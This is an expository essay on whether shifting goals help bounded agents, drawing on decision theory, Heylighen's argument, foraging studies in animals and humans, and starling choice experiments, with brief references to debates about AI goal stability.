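# Is goal inconsistency a functional adaptation that capable agents need?

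## The question and six meanings of goal inconsistency

Goal inconsistency is an umbrella term for the ways in which an agent's wants and actions fail to fit one steady aim. Animals leave a patch of food before they have emptied it, people grow bored with work they chose, and both want different things at different times of day. Some of this looks irrational, but some of it may be what lets a creature with little time and poor information get by in a changing world.

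AI researchers care about the question because it bears on what advanced systems will pursue. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that an intelligent agent has reason to protect its ultimate goals from change, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still holds them later. Humans do not much resemble such an agent. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) calls them "a hot mess", and the blogger nostalgebraist asks, in *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals*, why anyone assumes an AI's goals will be fixed when human goals often change. The case for worrying about a machine that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences is much weaker if every capable agent needs shifting motivation, but not if only evolved bodies need it.

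An agent pursues a *terminal goal* (Bostrom calls it "final") for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* only as a means to something else. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives happiness as an example of a terminal goal for a hedonist, and obedience to a moral law as one for a deontologist. Money is instrumental for most people, because they can say what they want it for.

### Six phenomena in one day

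Ruth, an office worker, starts a dull quarterly report at nine and drops it at half past ten to work on a client's contract. At noon she wants lunch far more than she did at eleven. In the canteen she leaves the last apple in the bowl, though yesterday she took the apple when there was also an orange. Then she eats a slice of cake, after resolving that morning to eat none for a month.

Suppose Ruth works to keep her job, and working on the contract would now help her do that more than another hour on the report. Her move to the contract is then *activity switching*, a change of activity in which the underlying goal stays the same. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a cyclist on the way to meet a friend stops to mend a flat tyre. The cyclist's immediate goal is now a working bicycle, but the purpose of the trip is still to meet the friend. Even if boredom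 prompted Ruth's switch, it would still be activity switching, because the classification depends on what the two activities are for.

Lunch, by contrast, involves a *state-dependent preference*, one that varies with the agent's internal state or surroundings, as people want food more when they are hungry. We can distinguish this from activity switching by holding the options and Ruth's knowledge of them constant and changing only her state. If she now ranks the same sandwich above the same hour of work, having previously ranked it below, her preference depends on her state. The report involved no such reversal, because the only thing that changed was how much each task would do for her job. *Causality in the human niche* also lists hunger, alongside the flat tyre, as a reason why goals change. But the fed person no longer wants food, whereas the cyclist still wants to see the friend. Whether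 anything deeper has changed in the fed person, who presumably wanted to be nourished all along, is a further question.

The apple example involves the formal theory of choice. A set of choices shows *choice inconsistency* when it breaks a rule of rational choice under a given description of the options. One such rule, *transitivity*, requires anyone who prefers a to b and b to c to prefer a to c. Otherwise, no ranking of the three fits those preferences. Another rule, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires that a preference between two options not depend on whether an inferior third option is available.

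Real choosers don't always pick the same option, so *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) gives two versions of the independence rule for proportions of choices. Suppose Ruth picks an apple over a pear six times in ten, and when a bruised banana is added, she takes it one time in ten. The strong version, the constant-ratio rule, requires the apple and pear to keep their ratio of 3 to 2, so they should get 54 and 36 per cent of her choices. The weaker version, regularity, requires only that neither the apple's share nor the pear's go up when the banana is added.

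Ruth appears to break the independence rule, because she chose nothing over an apple but chose the apple once an orange she did not want was also there. The case comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, where a polite dinner guest will not take the last piece of fruit. One response is to redescribe the options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the philosopher John Broome holds that either the context changes how the agent perceives an option, in which case the description should include the change, or it makes no difference to the option at all. "The last apple" and "an apple with an orange left over" are then two different options, and Ruth's choices are consistent. But redescription can make any behaviour consistent, so a charge of choice inconsistency is meaningful only if someone fixes the descriptions of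 the options beforehand.

A change of state can also look like choice inconsistency. Schuck-Paim and colleagues describe a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight afterwards, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her choices form a circle, but they are not inconsistent, because she was in a different state each time. Researchers can distinguish state-dependent preference from choice inconsistency by returning the chooser to the same state before every choice and checking whether the circle persists.

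*Internal conflict* exists when parts of one agent favour different actions because different rewards drive them. In Ruth's case, the rewards are the cake's sweet taste now and good health later. A list of her choices cannot establish this conflict, because someone who longs for cake every day but always refuses it chooses consistently despite being conflicted. The evidence has to come from the mechanisms behind the choices. A researcher would need to find the separate rewards, satisfy or remove one of them, and see whether the pull towards the action it favours goes away.

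But internal conflict can produce choice inconsistency. Suppose Ruth ranks cake over fruit over soup for taste, fruit over soup over cake for health, and soup over cake over fruit for thrift, and she chooses between any two foods by a majority of these rankings. She then prefers cake to fruit, fruit to soup, and soup to cake. Each of the three rankings is transitive, but her overall preferences form a cycle. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences reports a general result by Steedman and Krause that no rule for combining such partial preferences both meets four plausible conditions and always yields a complete and transitive overall ranking.

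*Goal change* is a change over time in what an agent pursues for its own sake. A broken resolution like Ruth's is weak evidence of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* presents the traditional account of weakness of will, in which a person acts freely and intentionally against her own better judgment. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* discusses Richard Holton's rival account, in which the central cases are people who revise an intention they should have kept. On both accounts, Ruth fails by a standard that still applies to her. She may even have felt no conflict. The same encyclopedia's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes series of choices that serve a person's concerns badly although each choice looks fine. Thirty slices of cake, each harmless on its own, would be such a series.

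What she pursues after the temptation has passed helps distinguish goal change from conflict. If she renews the resolution, she still cared about her health when she ate the cake. If she drops it for good, her goal may have changed, or she may have read that cake is harmless and still want to be healthy. Some authors hold that all apparent preference change is like this second case, with the underlying preferences staying the same. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences cites evidence against this view, including the effects of habit and parental influence, and correlations between bodily changes and behaviour. Habit and parental influence seem the better evidence, because a link between blood sugar and feeding fits a stable preference that depends on bodily state just as well.

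*Run-to-run variability* means different outcomes when the same system attempts the same task again. It is hard to observe in people, because Ruth cannot repeat the same morning from the same starting point. A language model can be restarted from an identical starting point, and it may still give different answers to the same prompt because it picks each next word partly at random from the likely continuations. The system learns nothing between runs and carries no history from one to the next, so differences between the results cannot come from a change in its goal over time. Nor do they show that the system lacks a goal, since an archer who aims at the same target every time still scatters arrows around it.

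*Coherence* is the degree to which an agent's behaviour fits the pursuit of one stable set of goals. Activity switching does not reduce coherence, a change of terminal goal reduces it considerably, and the other phenomena fall in between, depending on their causes.

### Utility functions and learning agents

Decision theorists represent a stable set of preferences with a *utility function*, which assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are transitive and complete, meaning for completeness that the agent can compare any two options. When outcomes depend on chance, the numbers must also show how far apart the options are. In an example from the encyclopedia's *Decision Theory*, someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between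 Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. This equals the lottery's *expected utility*, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability.

A utility function can take the agent's state as an input. If lunch is worth 9 to Ruth when she is hungry and 2 after she has eaten, and an hour's work is worth 5 either way, she can eat at noon and work at two without any change in her utility function. An agent also doesn't have to calculate its utility function to have one. The function describes the agent's preferences, and it can fit a creature that acts out of habit.

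Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, has a vocabulary of its own. At each step the agent finds itself in a *state*, takes an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and lands in a new state. Its *policy* is its rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. The *value* of a state s under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

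V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

If Ruth were an agent of this sort, her hunger and the arrival of the contract would be parts of the state, and a single fixed policy could produce everything she did that morning. Internal conflict would require at least two reward signals, each with its own estimates of value. A policy that acts partly at random would produce run-to-run variability. Learning changes the policy but not necessarily the goal, since the agent may have found a better way to get the same reward. We also cannot infer an agent's terminal goal from its reward, because designers use reward to shape behaviour, and the trained agent may come to pursue something that only correlated with reward during training.

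### The argument that capable agents need inconsistency

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that inconsistency is an asset. On this account, natural selection has equipped organisms with "vicarious selectors", internal stand-ins for selection that reject a bad move before it can kill. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. An organism has an immense variety of these selectors, different contexts trigger different ones, and they often conflict. If a twig cracks while an animal is approaching something, fear that had been too weak to affect its behavior can take over and make it flee. Heylighen calls the resulting inconsistency "not a bug, but a feature" and holds that truly intelligent AI must be flexible in the same way. Heylighen also argues against a fixed utility function because so many variables interact in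 an open environment that no physically possible computer could evaluate all the outcomes.

Spelled out with the gaps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. Bounded agents (agents with limited time, memory, knowledge or computation) do better in uncertain, changing environments when their motivation shifts with context.
2. Such shifting is inconsistency in goals and not only in means.
3. No agent with a fixed goal gets the same benefit at acceptable cost.
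4. What holds for animals and small learning agents holds for capable AI.

Therefore capable AI will not develop coherent terminal goals.

The argument works only if "shifting" means the same thing throughout, and in Heylighen's examples it does not. People who eat without restraint when hungry and remember their diet when less hungry have a state-dependent preference. The animal that flees at the sound of a twig may have wanted to stay alive all along, in which case it has only switched activities. Heylighen also notes that language models give different answers to different prompts, which is dependence on surroundings, and that they choose among plausible continuations at random, which is run-to-run variability. Evidence that animals gain from switching activities would support premise 1 but not premise 2, because activity switching by definition leaves the goal unchanged.

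Premise 2 also depends on where one looks for the goal. An agent may have a *higher-order objective*, a fixed standard by which it selects its changing goals, and its shifts are then consistent by that standard. For biologists the obvious candidate is fitness, and they can often show that an animal's varied behaviour serves it. But the animal itself pursues food, warmth and mates rather than fitness, and these may well be its terminal goals, regardless of how they helped its ancestors reproduce. The same behaviour can therefore be consistent when judged by fitness and inconsistent when judged by the animal's own goals, so anyone who defends or attacks premise 2 has to say which standard they are using.

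The computational point bears on premise 3 but proves less than Heylighen needs. It rules out an agent that pursues a fixed goal by scoring every possible course of action, but not one that uses shortcuts. A chess player, for example, wants to win throughout the game but doesn't examine every possible game. Heylighen would reply that the shortcuts have to be selectors independent of the one goal, or there would again be too many possibilities to evaluate. That is a claim about how minds can be built, and it needs separate evidence.

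Heylighen's own account makes premise 4, the step from animals to AI, harder to defend. Animals got their values from the need to stay alive, and Heylighen holds that language models have no such need and take their values mostly from the people who wrote their training texts. If so, a language model could be inconsistent because it imitates inconsistent people, whether or not inconsistency helps it. Others expect capable systems to become more consistent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that advanced AI is under pressure to become goal-directed, that is, to consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

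### Adaptation, by-product and defect

Calling boredom or shifting appetite a *functional adaptation* makes a claim about its history as well as its usefulness. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) defines an adaptation as an inherited and reliably developing characteristic that arose through natural selection because it helped, directly or indirectly, with reproduction while it was evolving. So the trait must bring a benefit, some mechanism must produce that benefit, and selection must have favoured the mechanism for that reason. Boredom, for example, might benefit an animal by getting it away from unrewarding activities. The mechanism would track how rewarding an activity is and make it unpleasant to continue when the reward is low. For boredom to be an adaptation, ancestors with this mechanism must also have left more descendants because of that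 benefit.

A by-product lacks this history. Bones are white because they contain calcium, which selection presumably favoured for properties such as strength rather than for its colour. Boredom could likewise be a side effect of attention running down, and it would then have no function even if it did no harm. A by-product may also turn out useful later. Gould and Vrba (1982) coined the word *exaptation* for features that now enhance fitness although selection did not build them for their current role. Present usefulness is therefore poor evidence of adaptation. Buss and colleagues look instead for signs of special design, such as complexity, efficiency, reliability and precision, that would be very improbable in a side effect or an accident.

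A defect makes the agent do worse, but the setting in which a behaviour is observed can mislead researchers about whether it is a defect. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, point out that a rule which performs well where it evolved may perform very badly in a new environment such as the laboratory. Researchers may also be wrong about what the best behaviour is, because the problem they set is simpler than the one the animal evolved to solve. An animal that chooses badly in an experiment may therefore still be following a rule that works well on average outside it.

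For artificial agents, training or a designer's choice takes the place of natural selection. If training keeps a tendency to switch goals because switching raised the reward, the tendency has a function in much the same sense. If the tendency came from the training data and nothing favoured it, it is a by-product.

None of this yet shows that a useful trait is a necessary one. Buss and colleagues require an adaptation to be beneficial, on average, relative to its drawbacks and to the alternative designs "available to selection". Selection acts only on variants that exist, so it can favour a trait that is neither the only way nor the best way to do its job. Sweat glands help people keep a steady temperature, for example, but dogs manage largely by panting. Premise 3 covers the designs that evolution never tried as well as those it did. Supporting it requires showing that an agent with a fixed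 goal cannot get the benefit of shifting motivation by other means, such as planning or better estimates of what each activity is worth, or that doing so takes too much time, memory or computation. What counts as too much depends on how limited the agent's resources are, and a computation far beyond a starling's capacity may be trivial for a data centre.

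## Foraging theory: switching activities in pursuit of one goal

Foragers often move on before the food runs out. A starling leaves a lawn that still has grubs in it, and a berry picker goes to the next bush before the first one is bare. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out when a forager should leave to gather as much food per minute as possible. His *marginal value theorem* applies when food lies in separate patches, each patch yields less as the forager depletes it, and travelling between patches takes time and yields nothing.

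### When to leave a patch

Suppose travel takes T minutes and the forager gathers g(t) berries in its first t minutes in a patch. It repeats the same cycle of travelling and feeding, so its average rate over a long period is g(t)/(t + T). Its current rate, written g′(t), is the number of berries per minute it is picking at that moment. While the current rate is above the average, staying longer pulls the average up, just as a good mark raises a student's average. Once the current rate is lower, every further minute pulls the average down. The average is therefore highest if the forager leaves when the two are equal:

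g′(t) = g(t)/(t + T)

In *MVT Explorer*, an interactive version of the theorem, Pavlic (2026) describes the best average rate as an opportunity cost of time, or what the forager gives up by staying another minute where it is.

Say a patch yields 10√t berries after t minutes, so that the current rate is 5/√t.

| Minutes in patch | Berries gathered | Current rate | Average with 4 minutes' travel | Average with 9 minutes' travel |
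|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 20 | 2.50 | **2.50** | 1.54 |
| 9 | 30 | 1.67 | 2.31 | **1.67** |
| 16 | 40 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

When travel between patches takes four minutes, the best stay is four minutes, averaging 2.5 berries a minute. When travel takes nine minutes, the best stay is nine minutes, averaging 1.67 berries a minute. A forager that stays nine minutes when travel takes only four gets ten more berries from each patch, but its average falls from 2.5 to 2.31 berries a minute. If it stayed 96 minutes in each patch, it would average less than one berry a minute.

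When patches differ, the forager should leave each one when its current yield falls to the same rate. Suppose travel takes four minutes, half the patches are as before and the other half yield twice as much. The best average is now about 3.95 berries a minute, which the forager achieves by spending 6.4 minutes in each rich patch and 1.6 in each poor one. The poor patches yield as much as they did before, but the forager should spend less than half as long in each as before because better patches are available.

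This is circular because the best average depends on when the forager leaves, and when it should leave depends on the best average. In *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026) solved this by guessing an average, calculating the leaving times it implied, simulating the average those times would produce, and repeating until the two averages matched. An animal can manage with less computation because, as Zalabak et al. (2026) point out, the threshold is a running tally of past rewards, which requires no simulation of the future. Heylighen objected that an agent with a fixed goal would have too many outcomes to evaluate. This agent only has to compare two numbers, although its world is also very simple.

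### Changing means and changing ends

The forager in the example stops what it is doing every four minutes but wants food the whole time. This is activity switching, so it doesn't support premise 2, that shifting motivation is inconsistency in goals. Preferring one bush at noon and another at 12:05 isn't choice inconsistency either, because a half-stripped bush is a different option from a full one.

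Real animals respond to travel time as the theorem predicts. In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, all four monkeys stayed longer in a patch when the delay before the next one was longer. Scholey and colleagues reanalysed data from people playing two computer games and from rats pressing levers for sugar water. Both species stayed longer in rich patches than in poor ones, and longer in the same kind of patch when the surroundings were poor. I think these results bear on goals as well as timing. A monkey that left a patch simply because it had lost interest in the reward would have no reason to stay longer when the next patch took longer to reach.

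Leaving a patch can also reflect a change in what the animal wants. Grima, Haberkern and colleagues (2025), in *Foraging as an ethological framework for neuroscience*, describe animals that prefer protein-rich food when they are short of protein. Such an animal might leave a sugary patch that still yielded plenty of calories. Feeding it protein beforehand should remove this state-dependent preference. Diving animals are a mixed case. Houston, Fayet and McNamara (2025), in *Optimal diving*, argue that returns underwater need not diminish, and that both the supply of prey and the animal's aerobic capacity affect how long it should stay down. A seal may therefore have to leave plentiful prey because it needs air.

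An animal that stops feeding to look for a mate may have changed its own goal, although both activities serve the goal of fitness. Neither goal changes when an animal moves between patches of the same food, because it is seeking food throughout.

### How long foragers really stay

People and animals tend to leave later than they should. In *Ageing is associated with exaggerated overstaying in foraging behaviour* (Wolpe, Scott and colleagues, 2025), 350 adults, about a third of them 65 or older, played a ten-minute online game in which they milked cows by holding down a key. The flow of milk fell exponentially, and moving to the next cow took four seconds. The four kinds of cow combined a high or low initial flow with a fast or slow decline, and players could tell them apart only by watching the milk come in.

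The optimal stay ranged from 2.05 seconds with the worst cows to 7.5 seconds with the best. On average, players stayed longer with better cows, but they overstayed with every kind, by 1.6 to 2.6 seconds. They left when the flow had dropped to between 0.25 and 0.35 litres a second, below the optimal threshold of 0.44. Players who overstayed more collected less milk. Older adults overstayed more than younger ones, even after the researchers controlled for processing speed, planning ability, apathy and depressive symptoms.

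In *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning*, Harhen and Bornstein (2022) analysed data from 116 people who dug for gems on a series of planets in a game. Each dig yielded on average about a fifth as much as the one before on poor planets, half as much on neutral ones and four fifths as much on rich ones. People stayed too long only on poor and neutral planets, and left rich ones at about the right time. In *Dopamine Modulates Dynamic Decision-Making during Foraging*, Le Heron and colleagues (2020) found that every participant in another milk-collecting game overstayed, by eight seconds on average.

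In at least one exception, *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task*, rats stayed too long in a patch when the delay between patches was short and left too early when it was long. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* compared 52 people with 18 gerbils on two different tasks, and cautions that patch-leaving behaviour seen in one kind of experiment may not appear in others.

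### Why they overstay

One possible reason is that foragers have to learn how good a patch is. Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2020), in *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions*, modelled an ideal forager that updates its beliefs each time it finds food or fails to. When very uncertain about a patch, even this forager stays too long in poor patches and leaves rich ones too soon. This could explain why people overstayed on the poor planets in Harhen and Bornstein's game, but not why they overstayed by 2.6 seconds with the best cows in Wolpe and colleagues' game.

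Harhen and Bornstein propose that foragers are also uncertain about the wider environment. In their model, a forager sorts planets into types as it goes, and the less sure it is of a planet's type, the less it values leaving. Two findings support this. Participants overstayed less in the last two blocks of the game than in the first two, and on poor and neutral planets they overstayed more just after a rare move to a different type of planet. The model also fitted 64 per cent of participants better than either of two rival models.

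But learning cannot be the whole explanation. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, the optimal stay was 89 seconds with short travel and 147 seconds with long travel. The rats began each session near or below the optimal stay and then stayed longer and longer, in some conditions for nearly twice the optimum. If they had overstayed because they were still learning about their surroundings, the error should have shrunk. Wolpe and colleagues designed their game to need very little learning, and their players' behaviour was stable from the first half to the second.

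Switching may also have drawbacks that the experimenter leaves out, such as mental effort. If each move in the berry example took mental effort equivalent to losing five berries, the best length of stay when travel takes four minutes would rise from four minutes to about 6.6. An observer who ignored the effort would call this overstaying. But as with redescribing options, someone could justify any length of stay by assuming a hidden drawback, so such an explanation needs separate evidence.

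Clarke, Hunt and Hughes (2022), in *Foraging as sampling without replacement*, discuss evidence that many animals take food in runs of one type, and that some pollinators pass over equally rewarding flowers of other types. People also collect targets on a screen in runs, mainly when the targets are hard to tell from the distractors, as we would expect if holding several targets in mind takes effort. Clarke and colleagues also reanalysed a classic record of a chick pecking at two types of grain, and estimated that, with equal numbers of each type left, the chick would pick the same type again about four times in five. However, these are switches between types of target, and moving from one cow to an identical-looking one should take less effort.

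A third explanation is commitment. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, asked people to fill nets with octopus, crab or fish. A net could hold only one type, so switching meant emptying it, and only full nets earned a reward. The quantities on offer drifted and sometimes jumped, which often made it worth starting again. The 30 healthy participants stuck with their current catch more than a near-optimal model that sampled possible future offers, and this bias grew as the net filled up. As it filled, better offers of other seafood also lost their influence on people's choices faster than a collapse in the current offer did.

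Attention seems to play a part in this persistence. In a separate memory task, participants located the symbol for their current catch faster and more accurately than the other symbols, and those with a larger accuracy advantage tended to be more persistent. Holton and colleagues suggest that constant re-evaluation is demanding and distracting, so concentrating on the chosen goal can help. In this game, however, participants stuck with their goals for too long. Among 26 patients with brain lesions, those with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the vmPFC of the title, an area low in the front of the brain) were less committed and did better as a result.

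The goal that Holton and colleagues describe, a netful of crab, is instrumental, since it matters only for the reward. People can evidently be stubborn or fickle about means while their ends stay the same. The cow game had no net to fill, so commitment applies to it less directly, but Wolpe and colleagues suggest that players may have seen staying with a cow as persistence at the task. The players who overstayed most also responded most strongly to differences between cows, which supports this suggestion because we would not expect it from people who had stopped paying attention.

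Finally, foragers are erratic. Scholey and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a forager's leaving times was typically 20 to 50 per cent of its average stay, even for the same type of patch in the same surroundings. They modelled the chance of leaving at each time step as

p(leave) = 1/(1 + exp(c + Br))

where r is the current reward, B is the weight the forager gives it, and c is a constant bias. As the reward falls, leaving becomes more likely but never certain. Scholey and colleagues suggest that foragers overstay because they set B too high for their surroundings. The fitted value of c was negative for almost everyone, which the researchers describe as a bias towards leaving. This is weak evidence of fickleness, because a negative c means only that a forager getting nothing at all would more likely than not leave at the next step.

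Erratic timing can be a reason to aim to leave late. In the berry example with four minutes' travel, leaving three minutes early cuts the average from 2.5 to 2.0, while leaving three minutes late cuts it only to about 2.4. If a forager's stays fall two minutes either side of its target, its best target is nearly five minutes instead of four. This effect is probably too small to explain why people in Wolpe and colleagues' study stayed with the worst cows almost twice as long as they should have.

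### Did evolution favour fickleness?

Foragers that mistime leaving a patch mostly leave too late. If selection had favoured fickleness as such, we would expect them to leave too early at least as often. The theorem gives no reason to expect fickleness either. It implies that foragers do best when they respond to how the present patch compares with the average, which should keep them where they are when the next patch is far away.

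A defender of fickleness could reply that animals tend to overstay, so they need a push to leave. Boredom might provide that push, and without it they might overstay even more. The experiments don't rule this out, since none compared foragers that could get bored with foragers that could not.

It is also unclear whether overstaying is a mistake outside the laboratory. Le Heron and colleagues note that the theorem leaves out the danger of meeting a predator between patches, the risk of starving where patches are sparse, and other things an animal has to do, such as grooming or finding a mate. Some of these could make it worth staying longer than the theorem's optimal time. In that case selection would have favoured extra persistence, whereas if overstaying is a mistake, selection has left animals too slow to switch. Either way, premise 1 is easier to defend as a claim that animals gain from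 switching at the right time than as a claim that they gain from being easily diverted.

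## When the best choices break the rules of consistent choice

A forager that leaves a half-empty patch breaks no rule of rational choice, but some other animals seem to. In 1999 the biologists Hurly and Oseen found that wild hummingbirds choosing between two flowers preferred the one with the steadier supply of nectar. With three flowers on offer, the birds preferred the one of intermediate steadiness. This breaks a rule called independence of irrelevant alternatives, because adding a flower changed which of the other two the birds preferred. Natural selection may favour such behaviour, because in some environments an animal that always takes the highest food on a fixed ranking, whatever the ranking, will eat less than one that doesn't.

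### How richer surroundings reverse a choice

Suppose an animal searches for 10 minutes, finds prey A and prey B together, and has time to catch only one. Prey A contains 10 units of energy and takes 10 minutes to eat, while prey B contains 4 units and takes 2 minutes. If the animal always takes A, it gets 10 units every 20 minutes, or 0.50 a minute. If it always takes B, it gets 4 units every 12 minutes, or 0.33 a minute. So it should take A.

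Now suppose half of all encounters offer prey C instead, which contains 30 units and takes 10 minutes to eat. An animal that takes A when it can't have C gets an average of 40 units in 40 minutes from every two encounters, or 1.00 unit a minute. If it takes B instead of A, it gets 34 units in 32 minutes, or 1.06 units a minute. B is now the better choice, although neither A nor B has changed.

The reason is opportunity cost, as in the marginal value theorem. Choosing A over B brings 6 more units but takes 8 more minutes, or 0.75 units for each extra minute. That is worthwhile if the animal averages 0.50 units a minute, but not if it averages 1.00. The best choice changes when C turns up in a quarter of encounters, where both policies average 0.75 units a minute.

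So far this is only a state-dependent preference, since the animal's surroundings have changed. But suppose the animal doesn't know whether C is common, and that worthless, unripe Cs are found wherever C is common. It should take A if it sees only A and B, but B if it also sees an unripe C, even though it never eats the unripe C. This choice breaks the independence rule because doing so gets the animal the most food.

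### Options that carry news about the future

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, modelled a forager that maximises its long-term rate of energy gain while foods vanish and reappear. The forager's best choices can be inconsistent. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, this requires only that the options available now indicate which options are likely soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle from the others.

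A simplified version of the model has three foods. A gives 20 units of energy in 20 minutes, B gives 8 in 5 minutes and C gives 18 in 10 minutes. A and C disappear after the first minute, whether or not the forager takes them. B is either there the whole time or never there. The table compares what the forager can get in 20 minutes.

| Foods on offer | Best plan | Energy | Best plan with another first choice | Energy |
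|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B four times | **32** | A | 20 |
| B and C | C, then B twice | **34** | B four times | 32 |
| A and C | A | **20** | C, then nothing | 18 |
| A, B and C | C, then B twice | **34** | B four times | 32 |

When only two foods are available, the forager should choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. These choices form a circle, which breaks transitivity, so any forager with a fixed ranking of the three foods must do worse with at least one pair. When all three foods are available, the forager should choose C over A, which breaks the independence rule because adding B reverses the choice. The loss from a fixed ranking can be small in this example. A forager that ranks C first, B second and A third loses 2 units when it meets A and C without B, and nothing otherwise.

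Unlike the diner whose appetite changed over dinner, McNamara and colleagues' forager could be equally hungry each time. The University of Bristol gives a similar example of a property developer who renovates and sells one house at a time. Because some houses take longer to renovate than others, having a third house available can change which of the other two is the better buy.

Houston, McNamara and Steer had already described another route to intransitive choice in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (2007). In their model, an option the animal does not choose can insure it against a run of bad luck later. In a simple hypothetical case, a small bird will starve tonight unless it finds a meal today. It has three possible sources of food, and any that are available in the morning stay available all day.

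- Source A takes half a day and is safe, but the bird finds a meal there only half the time.
- Source B takes the whole day and always supplies a meal, but a hawk kills the bird one time in five.
- Source C takes half a day and always supplies a meal, but a hawk kills the bird one time in ten.

Given A and B, the bird should choose B, because it survives 80 per cent of the time there and only 75 per cent if it tries A twice. Given B and C, it should choose C and survive 90 per cent of the time. Given A and C, it should try A in the morning and go to C only if that fails, which raises its chance of survival to 95 per cent. Choosing B over A, C over B and A over C also forms a circle. With all three available, the bird should start with A, so adding C reverses its choice between A and B, even on days when it finds a meal at A and never visits C.

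### Does a richer description restore consistency?

The economist Herbert Gintis replied to McNamara and colleagues that the choices only seem inconsistent. According to the Santa Fe Institute, his point about the options was that "there are in fact more than three of them". The forager in the table is choosing among four courses of action: C followed by two Bs (34 units), four Bs (32), A (20), and C followed by nothing (18). It always picks the highest-yielding one available. The small bird's choices also fit a single ranking, with A backed up by C at the top, then C, then B, then A with no backup.

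Gintis is right about this, and McNamara and colleagues call the behaviour "apparently irrational". An observer who gives each food a fixed score will mispredict what the forager does, so its choices among foods really are inconsistent. But its choices among futures are consistent, so they don't expose it to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone with circular preferences poorer. It also has the same goal throughout, to get as much energy as it can. This kind of inconsistent choice is therefore not evidence of the inconsistent goals that premise 2 requires.

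A redescription explains a choice when it identifies a fact that affects the choice and implies what the chooser would do if that fact were different. If the forager takes A over C only because B won't be available later, it should switch to C once it learns that B will always turn up. If it keeps taking A, the explanation is wrong.

Redescribing the options explains nothing if a food counts as a new option merely because the other foods on offer have changed. Three foods make three pairs, so a chooser who always picks the same food from each pair can have any of eight patterns of preference. Transitivity rules out the two circular ones. With four foods, it rules out 40 of 64 patterns. But if "A offered with B" and "A offered with C" are different options, it rules out none, and even someone who settled each preference by tossing a coin would count as consistent. Experiments on animals can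 avoid this problem by testing the proposed difference between options separately from the choices it is meant to explain.

### Starlings and hunger

Inferior options, which researchers call decoys, often sway people's choices between better ones. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspected that decoys might affect animals for a simpler reason. An experimenter can describe the options to a person, but a starling has to learn about them by trying them. Some decoys contain more food than others, so a bird that has trained with one of these may be less hungry when it chooses.

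Researchers gave starlings a choice between a larger amount of food after a longer delay and a smaller amount after a shorter one. Both options gave half a unit of food per second of delay. Two decoys gave half as much per second, but one of them provided more food over a whole session because the birds had to wait a minute between trials whatever they chose.

In the first test, the researchers used extra food instead of decoys to imitate each decoy's effect on the birds' intake. The birds preferred the larger amount more strongly when they had eaten less. Six starlings trained with the actual decoys also tended to prefer the larger amount more when the decoy was the less generous one, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Their preference also grew faster over the session with the less generous decoy. For six other starlings, the researchers evened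 out intake with extra food and found no difference between the decoys.

With only six birds in a group, the experiment could have missed a small effect of the decoys themselves. But hunger predicts the results of all three tests, including the disappearance of the effect when intake was equal. The birds' preferences depended on their hunger, which looked like inconsistent choice because earlier descriptions of such choices did not record it.

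### Starlings and useless information

*Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) reports a stranger preference in starlings, which hunger doesn't explain. The birds preferred an option that led to food 20 per cent of the time over one that led to food 50 per cent of the time. With the first option, a signal straight after the choice showed whether food was coming, while the second option's signals gave no information. The outcome came ten seconds after the choice with both options, and the birds could do nothing to change it.

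By the end of training, six starlings were choosing the informative option 99.9 per cent of the time, and so missed 60 per cent of the food they could have had. Their preference was just as strong when the researchers cut that option's chance of food to 15 per cent and then to 10 per cent. At 5 per cent they still chose it about three quarters of the time on average, and they abandoned it only when it never led to food. They also knew what the signals meant. Given a direct choice between signals, they picked the one for certain food over the uninformative ones more than 80 per cent of the time, and the one for no food about 5 per cent of the time.

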